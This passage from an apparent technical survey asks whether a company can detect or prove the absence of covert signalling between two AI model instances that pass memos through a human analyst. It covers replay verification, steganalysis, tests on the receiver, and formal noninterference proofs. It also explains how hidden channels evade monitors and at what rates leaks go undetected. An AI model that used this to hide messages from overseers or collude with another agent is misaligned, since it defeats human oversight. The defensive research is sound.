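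The Center acknowledges that audits often fall short of this. A program that opens a file may be sending a signal, receiving one or doing neither. The audit records of the time listed the program, the file, the type of operation and whether it succeeded, but not the internal variable that carried the signal. An error message sometimes reveals the variable, but a successful operation doesn't. A user could also disguise a signal on one channel as noise on several. Auditing was impractical for some timing channels in shared hardware.

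Suppose an entry in the planning document changes at noon and changes back an hour later. A may have been signalling to B, B may have been signalling to A, or an employee may have corrected a mistake. The edit history shows who made each change, but the auditor can't identify a receiver if the software doesn't record who reads the document.

Auditors generally can't recover the message either, because the sender can encrypt it first, which makes it look like random noise. The Center considers only a constant stream of 0s or 1s to be unmistakable noise. If A always opens the memo with deliveries, the opening carries no information, but if the opening varies, A may be sending bits or may just be putting the day's main news first.

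A leak is even harder to detect when the secret is short. The Center gave the example of a 64-bit key that leaks in less than 11 minutes. It doubted that a later audit would notice such brief use, and thought an audit during the leak was even less likely to help. The supplier's identity is only four bits, so leaking it may leave almost no pattern to find.

### What to record when a person carries the text

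The log in the example lists each memo's time, length and items, which isn't enough for an audit. The auditor needs at least the following records.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| A's exact output, including drafts that nobody sent | Comparing it with a rerun, and seeing whether someone chose among several drafts |
| A's full input, model version, settings and random seed | Rerunning the model |
| Every change the analyst made, including dropped items | Separating A's choices from the analyst's |
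| The exact text B received, including layout and invisible characters | Seeing which signals could have survived, and finding text that bypassed the log |
| B's input, saved memory and output | Testing whether the memo's wording changed what B did |
| The time of each step | Looking for timing signals |

Software can find the analyst's changes by comparing A's output with B's input, so the analyst doesn't have to write down each one. The comparison won't show why an item is missing, so the auditor still has to ask the analyst. Two copies of every memo take up only about 2 megabytes a year, although A's and B's full conversations would take more.

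It matters where the software records the text. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg and colleagues note that an attacker who controls a server could log the text the model should have written and send something else. They therefore assume a log that is outside the attacker's control and accepts new entries but shows any later tampering. Recording the text again when it reaches B provides a second check.

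B must not be able to read these records. They contain everything A wrote, including whatever the analyst removed, so they would give A a wider channel to B than the memo does.

### Replay verification

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one, using random numbers it generates from a starting value called the seed. With the same model, input, settings and seed, it should pick the same tokens every time. In replay verification, the auditor uses a trusted copy of the model to check that the recorded text is what the input, settings and seed should have produced.

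Two honest runs can still differ. Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms, and that order can change with how busy the server is. The difference is tiny, but it can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed and drew the responses as a branching tree. About 5% of the points in the tree were forks. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own system, the figure was 0.2%.

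The checker works through the recorded text and calculates which token the seed should have selected at each position, given the recorded tokens before it. The model can do this for all positions in one pass, which is typically three to ten times faster than generating the text. Generating a second memo and comparing the two wouldn't help, because once they differ at one token, the rest of the text usually differs too.

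*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a scoring method that gives a token a poor score if harmless numerical differences are unlikely to explain it. The method can also help check whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. Rinberg and colleagues report that 300 tokens are enough to tell almost perfectly whether a provider has substituted a version that stores the model's numbers with much lower precision.

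### A tampered server

In November 2025, Rinberg and colleagues applied replay to detecting the theft of a model's weights (its parameters). In their scenario, an attacker has taken over the server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary responses for an outside accomplice to collect. A separate, trusted server replays a random sample of the responses. The sample must be unpredictable, or the attacker could hide data only in responses that won't be checked.

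If 1% of responses contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. An office that writes 250 memos a year would take almost two years to produce that many, so it should check every memo.

The researchers tested four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model wrote responses of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from real chats. The researchers used the tokens that the checker would accept to calculate their upper bound on how much an attacker could send, rather than trying out particular attacks. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the bound was less than 0.5% of what an attacker could send without the check. Stealing the weights of a 1-terabyte model from a server that sends out about a terabyte a day would therefore take more than 200 days instead of one.

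The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1%) for this result, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). An appendix defines the rate as the share of legitimate tokens that the checker wrongly labels "dangerous" and plots it in percent, so the lower figure is more likely to be correct and the abstract is probably missing a percent sign.

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, an innocent 800-token memo would set off eight false alarms on average. At 0.01%, there would be one in every 12 or 13 memos, or about 20 a year. An office could tolerate that if an alarm only led to a closer look. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a provider could hold back a response that fails the check and generate another. This would work for the memo because it waits for the analyst anyway.

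This bound may be too loose for the secrets in the example. According to the paper, a free choice from the whole vocabulary carries about 16 bits per token. If the 0.5% applies to that figure, the bound allows 0.08 bits per token, or 64 bits in a memo. That is enough to identify the supplier, and two memos could carry the key.

### Evidence that builds up

A patient attacker can keep each response within the normal range, so the auditor has to combine evidence from many responses. Rinberg and colleagues left the method to the system's operator. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes one.

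Counting the responses that contain a mismatch doesn't work well, because between 41% and 87% of normal responses in the tests contained at least one token that the replay wouldn't have picked. These normal mismatches mostly occur where two tokens are almost tied, so the monitor looks for responses with a mismatch where the replay clearly favoured one token. It uses seven definitions of "clearly" and averages the results.

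For each definition, the evidence starts at 1, and after every response the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(*x* − *q*)

Here *x* is 1 if the response contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and *q* is a cautious estimate of how often this happens in normal traffic. The monitor sets λ, the size of the bet, using only earlier responses. If *q* is 10% and λ is 5, a response with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a response without one halves it. If the true rate is also 10%, the average factor is exactly 1, so the bet is fair.

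The monitor raises the alarm when the evidence reaches 200. If the channel is not being used and the estimates of *q* are high enough, the evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with €1, plays only fair or losing games and never borrows. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching €200, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 0.5%. Allowing another 0.5% for the chance that the estimates are too low gives a limit of 1%, however long the monitor runs.

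Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models. For each, they used 250 normal responses for calibration and built 1,000 streams of 250 responses by drawing repeatedly from a separate set of 250. In the easier setting, the attacker doesn't know the seed. In the harder one, the attacker knows the seed and can make its changes resemble normal noise. The table shows how long the monitor took in the easier setting and how often it raised an alarm at three leak rates in the harder one.

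| Model | Easier setting: median responses before alarm | Harder setting: hidden bits per token | Harder setting: streams with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.0069; 0.0182; 0.0357 | 0%; 45.9%; 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.0096; 0.0238; 0.0464 | 0%; 0%; 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.0103; 0.0258; 0.0474 | 5.6%; 100%; 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.0068; 0.0165; 0.0304 | 0%; 0%; 0% |

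In the easier setting, the monitor caught every attack stream and raised no false alarms. In the harder setting, it largely failed on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, where normal mismatches are more common and make an attack harder to detect. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but the researchers caution that four models are too few to show whether this design is the cause.

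If an audit missed a channel running at the highest rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 0.0304 bits per token, each response, averaging about 280 tokens, could hide about 8.5 bits. Over 250 responses, that is about 2,100 bits, enough for 16 copies of the 128-bit key. An 800-token memo at the same rate would hide about 24 bits, so the first memo could identify the supplier and six could carry the key. Stealing a terabyte of weights at 8.5 bits per response would take almost a trillion responses. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that leaks this slow may be harmless for weights but not for small secrets.

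Even in the easier setting, the office would get an alarm only one to three weeks after the first leak if the alarm took six to 14 memos.

The researchers also tested the earlier method of Rinberg and colleagues on the same streams, raising an alarm at the first token it labelled "dangerous". It flagged 98–100% of the normal streams and none of the attack streams in the easier setting. It missed those attacks because it labels a token dangerous only if the token is both unlikely under the seed and ranked low by the model.

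The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Rinberg and colleagues never proposed that alarm rule, but their figures point to the same problem. A stream of 250 responses with 280 tokens each has 70,000 tokens. Even a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token would give about seven false alarms per stream, which can be far too many when auditing a year of memos.

The new monitor's 1% limit also holds only if the company collects the calibration responses while it knows that the server is honest, and calibrates again if the hardware, software, model or kind of prompt changes. The company could run A on old prompts instead of waiting a year for 250 memos. But a crisis that changes what goes into the memo could also invalidate the calibration. Because the 1,000 test streams reused the same 250 responses, they are weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in another setting.

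### What a perfect match leaves open

Replay shows whether the server ran the model faithfully, but it cannot show that the model's own output hides nothing. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case in a footnote, noting that their scheme offers no defence if the model reveals its weights as intended behaviour.

Suppose A itself, because of its training or its instructions, produces words that reveal the supplier to B. The trusted copy of A has the same parameters and receives the same input, so it produces the same words. All 800 tokens match, and the memo passes. The match is evidence that nobody altered the memo on the server, but it doesn't show why A produced those words. This case matters more to the company than an attack on the server, because the company is worried about what A itself might reveal to B.

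Replay can also miss a message sent by choosing between honest outputs. If someone generates four drafts and sends one, all four will pass replay, but the choice can carry up to two bits. Rinberg and colleagues therefore assume nobody can keep restarting the model until it gives a response that suits them, and they want the number of retries limited and open to audit. In an office, people often ask for another draft just because the first one reads badly. The auditor should keep the rejected drafts and a record of who chose between them.

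A company that rents a model usually can't do the replay itself because it doesn't have the weights. It has to rely on the provider or on an outside checker that the provider trusts with the weights.

### Looking for odd text

Statistical tests of the text avoid this blind spot because they check for signs of a message regardless of who put it there. The simplest filters check for suspicious patterns, such as long strings of numbers. A more advanced filter uses a language model to measure how unlikely the text is and flags anything too unlikely. Rinberg and colleagues consider both worthwhile as a first defence that takes few resources, but a capable sender can get past them by keeping the text natural.

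Any test for covert use of a channel needs a standard for what innocent text looks like. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* explains why this is difficult to establish for language models. To collect innocent examples, the auditor must already know which texts hide nothing. What is normal also varies between models, so examples from one may not suit another. Odd text can have a harmless cause, such as a quirk of training. The paper reproduces strangely worded reasoning by OpenAI's o3 and says it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

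When there is a reliable baseline, a simple test can be powerful. Suppose A has always opened nine memos out of ten with deliveries and the rest with the budget, and then opens ten of the next 20 with the budget. If each day's choice is independent, the chance of at least ten such openings at the old rate is about 1 in 140,000. But the cause could be innocent, such as a budget crisis. A could also keep to its usual proportions and still send up to 0.47 bits per memo, so the test would limit the channel without closing it.

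Testing many features at once leads to more false alarms. If the auditor tests 50 features of the wording, and the tests are independent with a 1% false-positive rate each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39%. Making each test stricter reduces false alarms but misses more real signals.

The company could have A write memos from a copy of the file with the supplier and the key removed, and use those memos as a baseline. This is easier than finding an innocent example of a model's reasoning. The company would still need enough memos for a comparison, and would have to assume that A doesn't treat the two files differently for some other reason.

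In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) proposes combining several kinds of evidence: statistics of the text, timing, the agents' use of tools, and whether what one agent writes predicts what later happens. The last could reveal a signal in the meaning as well as the wording. But each purchasing project has only one chosen supplier, so the auditor would need many projects to see whether certain features of A's memos go with certain suppliers. Ghanem also argues that below some rate of hidden communication, this kind of detection is no better than guessing. The paper doesn't yet show what that rate is, because its results are placeholders for measurements still to come.

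Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden messages can evade every efficient test of the text. A leak also needn't involve odd text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes research in which agents coordinated through statements that were each true and looked harmless, which made tests for hidden codes useless. A true sentence about a delay at a Korean port would pass such tests too.

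### Looking for an effect on the receiver

A hidden message is usually meant to change what somebody does. The auditor can therefore test whether B gets more out of a memo than an outsider would. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* turns this idea into a measure called the steganographic gap. The auditor picks a task and gives it to the suspected receiver and to a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Each does the task with and without the message:

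gap = receiver's improvement − trusted model's improvement

Suppose the task is to name the supplier, and each model has a 6.25% chance of guessing correctly without the memo. If the memo raises B's success rate to 50% and the trusted model's to 12.5%, B improves by 43.75 percentage points and the trusted model by 6.25. The difference of 37.5 points, about 86% of B's improvement, comes from something the trusted model can't use.

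If the memo mentions the Korean port, both models can narrow the choice to four suppliers and are right 25% of the time. The gap between their accuracies is zero, but the memo still violates the policy. The auditor should therefore also report the trusted model's improvement, which measures how much the memo's plain meaning reveals.

In the paper's tests on hidden reasoning by language models, the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the ability of the monitor. For the office, choosing the task may be harder than calculating the gap. An auditor who asks only about the supplier will learn nothing about a leak of the key. B could also give a wrong answer on purpose, which would make the gap look smaller.

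*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) avoids the special task by looking at what the receiver does in its normal work. The auditor takes a recorded prompt that contains the message, rewords the message without changing its meaning, and runs the receiver again. The auditor then does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model without the receiver's private instructions or memory. If the receiver's actions depend on the exact wording and the outsider's don't, the sender and receiver probably share a code.

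Denamganaï tried this in a simulated market with three buyers and three sellers, all running on DeepSeek v4-flash. Each of the five conditions had ten markets, and in two conditions a pair of sellers had a prearranged code. The measure is how much the receiver's actions change minus how much the outsider's do, on a scale where 1 is a complete change. It was 0.59 with the code alone. When the sender also stated an intention openly, it was 0.48 if the statement agreed with the code and 0.53 if it didn't. In the three conditions without a code, it was between −0.10 and −0.01.

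Monitors that only read the messages did much worse. One read the suspected sender's messages and answered "no" for all 50 markets, including the 20 with a code. Another read every seller's messages and raised an alarm in nine of the ten markets where nobody was colluding.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one model, one game and a code that the experimenter supplied. The agents also didn't know about the test. Denamganaï doesn't claim that the method would catch agents that anticipate it, or a code carried by a message's content instead of its phrasing.

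The test also needs an action to measure. A seller in the market has to set a price every hour, but B may not need the supplier's name right away. It could save the name and use it in a partner document a month later, so an auditor who tests B's response to the memo should count anything B writes to its saved memory as part of that response.

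## Which formal guarantees of confinement still hold?

An audit can miss a channel that somebody is using, so a company might prefer a mathematical proof that A cannot leak anything to B. Computer scientists have worked on such proofs since the early 1980s, starting from an exact definition of what it means for one party to have no influence on another.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, described a system as a machine that several users share. Commands change the machine's state, and each user sees an output that depends on the state. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from all the users. A does not interfere with B if, for every possible *w*,

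view(B, *w*) = view(B, *w* without A's commands)

In other words, deleting everything A ever did would change nothing that B sees. The definition is strict. If a file doesn't exist at the start, and the commands for creating, changing and deleting it don't interfere with B, then it must always appear to B that the file doesn't exist, whatever other users have done with it.

The definition doesn't depend on how a channel works, so it is more general than rules about access to files. It would have exposed the disk-quota channel that Millen's proof for the MITRE system missed, because the error message for a full disk would disappear if the secret process's commands were removed. The description of the system would have had to include that message.

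Goguen and Meseguer intended their approach for manual systems as well as computers, so in principle it covers an office. But they left out anything users learn outside the system, such as what the analyst hears in a meeting. They also left out forbidden facts that someone can infer from permitted ones, such as the supplier's identity from a delay at a Korean port.

### Checking one step at a time

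Nobody can check every possible sequence of commands individually. The unwinding theorem, from a second paper by Goguen and Meseguer, reduces the task to single steps. The auditor sorts the system's states into groups that look the same to B, then checks three conditions:

1. B gets the same output in any two states that look the same to B.
2. If the same command runs in two such states, the resulting states also look the same to B.
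3. A command from A never leads to a state that looks different to B.

If all three hold, A does not interfere with B, because a difference that B can't see never turns into one that B can see. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) proved that every secure system has some grouping that satisfies them. If an auditor's grouping fails, there may be a real channel, or the auditor may just need a different grouping.

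UC Davis' *Lecture 21* (2026) gives an example from the Secure Ada Target. Two states differ only in whether a secret file exists, and they look the same to a less privileged program that isn't allowed to read the file. The program tries to create a file with the same name, which works only if the secret one doesn't exist. It gets no error message, but it can write a 1 to the file and try to read it back. If it gets nothing, the secret file exists. The two states now look different, so condition 2 fails, and a secret process can send bits by creating files. *Lecture 21* adds that timing channels are much harder to treat this way, because the analyst would somehow have to make the order of events an attribute of the stored objects.

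### The memo breaks the rule by design

In the worked example, A interferes with B every working day. If you deleted everything A did this week, B would have no memos. A more trustworthy model or a more careful analyst wouldn't change this, because the purpose of the memo is to influence B.

The company could ask for a narrower guarantee, that B's view doesn't depend on the supplier. It could make 16 versions of the confidential file that differ only in the supplier's name, then run A on each with the same seed and otherwise identical input. If all 16 memos are identical, the memo reveals nothing about the supplier beyond what the rest of the file does. The result of the check doesn't reveal the supplier either, because it would be the same whichever supplier was the real one.

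This check would rarely succeed, since even a small change to the input can alter a model's wording. Checking the key the same way would take 2¹²⁸ runs. If A doesn't need the supplier's name for its work, deleting the name from the file gives the same guarantee with one run.

### Only through the analyst

A more realistic policy lets A influence B, but only through the analyst. Rushby illustrates this with a device that encrypts network messages. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, while the header goes around it because the network has to read the address. Everything that leaves the device should take one of these two routes.

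Ordinary noninterference can't express the requirement that messages pass only through the analyst. A policy that forbids the incoming side from interfering with the outgoing side blocks every message, while one that allows interference also allows a direct wire between the two sides. The policy has to be intransitive, meaning that A may influence the analyst and the analyst may influence B, but A may not influence B directly.

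Haigh and Young provided a workable definition in 1987. The auditor deletes only those of A's actions that no later action by the analyst could have passed on, and B's view must stay the same. If B can see A's edit to the shared planning document before the analyst acts, the office fails the test.

The definition does not measure how much the analyst passes on. An analyst who pastes a memo with 800 hidden bits satisfies it as well as one who sends a single "yes". Rushby leaves this open, saying in a footnote that specifying what the intermediate components must do is "a separate problem".

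The edit-history route also satisfies the definition, because it runs through the analyst's choice of items. The definition doesn't require the analyst to know what reaches B. Suppose the software hides A's edits from B until the analyst next does something, such as ordering stationery, and then shows B all of them. The office would still satisfy the definition, because the analyst acted after each edit.

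Proofs in this area have a poor record. Rushby says that Goguen and Meseguer's first method for such policies was incorrect. Haigh and Young's definition was sound, but Rushby argues that their unwinding theorem is either false or applies to very few systems. His replacement changes condition 2 to require that the two states look the same both to B and to whoever gives the command. Because of the earlier failures, he checked the proof with theorem-proving software.

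### Who controls what the analyst releases?

In 2001, Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed a condition called robust declassification. An attacker who interferes with a system should learn no more than one who only watches it. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) gives a one-line program that breaks this condition:

*p* := *u* × *s*

Here *p* is public, *s* is secret, and an untrusted party chooses *u*. The program reveals nothing about *s* if *u* is 0, and all of *s* if *u* is 1.

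*Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic) turns the condition into a check on program code. The programmer labels each variable by how secret and how trustworthy it is. The check rejects any program that releases a value an attacker could have affected, or lets such a value determine whether a release happens. The paper proves that every program that passes is robust.

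The main example is a password checker, which has to reveal whether a guess is right. An attacker could feed it another secret in place of a password and then try to guess that secret. A typical intransitive noninterference model treats this as secure because the information leaves through the permitted component, but the robustness check rejects it.

The memo also fails the robustness check, because the company doesn't trust A and A writes the text that the analyst releases. According to lecture notes from the University of Oregon, testing noninterference means comparing two runs, while testing robust declassification means comparing four. For the memo, the four runs combine two suppliers with two ways for A to behave. B receives the same memo for both suppliers if A ignores the supplier, but two different memos if A uses a code. A's behaviour therefore determines what B can learn, even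 if the analyst is honest.

Myers and colleagues recognised that robustness is too strict for some legitimate programs, such as a shop that sells information and lets an untrusted customer choose which item to buy. They therefore let a programmer endorse a value, which means treating it as trustworthy despite its source. The proof then assumes that an endorsed value could be anything. This is fine for the shop, because the owner is happy to sell either item. But if the analyst endorses a memo, the values the proof allows include a memo that contains the key.

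*Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) adds a restriction called transparent endorsement, which forbids endorsing information that its supplier could not have seen. In a sealed-bid auction, this would stop a bidder from submitting a copy of a rival's hidden bid. It doesn't help with the memo, because A can read everything it writes but the analyst may not recognise what the words convey.

These definitions are still changing. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading*, from November 2026, argues that the mathematics behind the original version doesn't extend well to programming languages.

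The table applies the three tests to different ways of informing B, assuming that the two instances have no other connection.

| What B receives | Noninterference | Only through the analyst | Robust declassification | Most that A can send in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's memo, which the analyst pastes | Fails | Holds | Fails | Over 13,000 bits |
| A's three-field form, which the analyst sends at a fixed time | Fails | Holds | Fails | 6 bits |
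| A form that trusted software fills in from records A can't change | Holds | Holds | Holds | Nothing |

None of the tests distinguishes the memo from A's form, although the memo could carry more than 2,000 times as many bits.

### Senders that adapt

A can also choose its next action based on what it has seen so far. Suppose software swaps the first two items of the memo on half of the days, at random. If A doesn't know when this will happen, the order B receives carries no information. But if the software writes each day's decision in the shared log before A starts work, A can reverse the items on swap days. B then always receives the order A intended, which conveys one bit per memo.

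An auditor who considered only fixed lists of choices by A would miss this leak, because the random swaps make every order possible for any such list. In 1990, Wittbold and Johnson proposed a stricter condition, nondeducibility on strategies. It requires that whatever B sees be possible under every strategy A might follow, where a strategy is a rule for choosing the next action based on what A has seen so far. The swapped memo fails this condition because B will never see the budget first if A's strategy is to make deliveries come first.

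Clark and Hunt's *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* shows that the extra condition is unnecessary for programs that make no random choices. *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2014) proves that nondeducibility on strategies is decidable for finite-state systems in which all parties can see a common clock, so an algorithm can always determine whether such a system satisfies it. Including the clock lets the analysis cover timing attacks. A program that sends one of 64 forms at four o'clock could have few enough states for such an analysis, but the analyst and the language models have too many.

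The condition also depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. If the analyst swaps the items in one memo out of ten and A can't predict when, either order is possible whatever strategy A uses. The order therefore passes the test, even though it carries 0.53 bits per memo.

### How a valid proof can stop applying

Daryl McCullough showed in the late 1980s that connecting two secure systems can make them insecure. In McCullough's example, each of two machines publicly reports whether it has handled an odd or even number of secret messages. Each machine also produces secret messages at random, so its report alone reveals nothing about the secret messages it received.

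When the two machines are connected so that each receives the other's secret messages, both count every message that passes between them. If one total is odd and the other is even, at least one secret message must have come from outside. McCullough proposed a stronger property, restrictiveness, which still holds when systems that have it are connected. A company that proves its log and its delivery software secure separately therefore needs a property like this to conclude that they are secure together.

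A proof about a design may also not hold for the finished software. Suppose the design specifies only that the six items are sent in some order. If any order is possible whatever A does, B learns nothing from the order. But a programmer might implement this by sending the items in the order A wrote them, which fits the design and gives A a channel of 9.5 bits a day. Sending them in alphabetical order would also fit the design, without giving A this channel.

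The National Computer Security Center gives a similar example about memory. If programs can request and release portions of a shared area while they run, they can signal to each other by doing so. Assigning the portions in advance removes the channel. The security policy is the same either way, so a proof about the policy alone doesn't show whether the channel exists. Goguen and Meseguer therefore wanted developers to verify the code as well as the design.

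The most serious problem is that these proofs need a description of what each part of the system does, and nobody has one for the analyst. A's developer has an exact description in one sense, because A's parameters determine what it computes, but these are billions of numbers that don't specify which memos A should write. Schroeder de Witt notes that an agent may write code that someone can certify, but certifying the code covers only part of the agent.

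Testing the text can't replace the missing specification. Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn proved in 2002 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden messages pass every efficient test. But according to Schroeder de Witt, no known scheme of this kind has a general guarantee against a monitor who deliberately alters the text. An analyst may therefore be able to disrupt a message that no efficient test would detect.

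### What a company can still prove

Physical separation still works for the routes it cuts, if the company knows about every connection, including any cache at the model's provider. It doesn't cover anything the analyst carries between the systems.

Removing the memo from the description of the office and proving that A and B are otherwise isolated could mislead, because this would also hide the edit-history route. Rushby reports that researchers once verified systems this way, by removing the intended channels and proving that the remaining parts were separate. Others later found a subtle flaw in the method, although the technique for proving complete separation held up well.

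Counting bounds also still hold. For example, a form with 64 versions can carry at most 6 bits. These bounds don't require a specification of A, B or the analyst, but they assume the auditor has counted everything B can receive from A, including any signal in the timing.

Counting also avoids the problem that McCullough found. Suppose B can also read a planning document in which A can change only the order of six entries. There are at most 64 × 720 = 46,080 combinations of form and document, so together they carry at most 15.5 bits. The auditor should count the versions that the software can deliver, since these may differ from the design. For example, if the software passes on extra spaces, there are more than 64 forms. By the strategic confinement argument, even a correct limit on bits does not limit harm.

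Finally, the company can prove properties of the software around the model. The program that checks the form is ordinary code, and its specification can be a short requirement that it pass on one of the 64 permitted forms, whatever A produces. The proof can treat A as a source of arbitrary input, so nobody needs to predict what A will write. For larger programs, *Nonmalleable Information Flow* presents a small programming language that provably enforces the paper's rules.

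Such a proof holds only if the computer runs the verified code correctly and the definition covers everything B can observe. The definition used by Myers and colleagues leaves out timing. It also treats a run that never finishes as indistinguishable from any other, so a program could pass their check and still leak a bit by freezing on some inputs. For the form, a separate timer that sends "unclear" at the deadline would close that gap.

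The proof also has to cover permissions. Rushby points out that the Bell–LaPadula model did not treat its own access tables as data and that, as a result, two of its published rules for a real system allowed leaks. In the office, A could send a bit by changing whether B may open a document, even if the document is empty.

The limits that Rinberg and colleagues proved for a tampered server belong here too, but they don't cover messages that A itself hides.

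All these proofs depend on the company having chosen the right policy. Goguen and Meseguer describe four steps: find out what an organisation needs, express it formally, model the system, and verify that the model meets the requirement. Only verification is purely mathematical. If the company forgets to list a damaging yes-or-no fact as secret, a correct proof won't protect that fact.

### Confining one AI or two

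Roman Yampolskiy extended Lampson's problem to AI in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012). Schroeder de Witt describes this line of work as restricting what a single agent can do and what information can flow to and from it. That work doesn't consider several trained agents that have to coordinate.

If only people receive an AI system's output, they learn nothing from a message they can't decode. But in the office, the analyst can pass on a message in the memo without understanding it, and B may be able to decode it.

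The company can return to the single-system case by drawing the boundary around both instances. It would assume that B knows everything in A's file, then restrict what B can send to outside partners. If B could send only one of 64 standard replies a day, at a fixed time, at most 6 bits a day would leave through those replies, whatever passed between A and B. But the company would have to give up its rule that B must not learn the supplier or the key. It would also lose most of the benefit of having B, whose job is to write original material for those partners.
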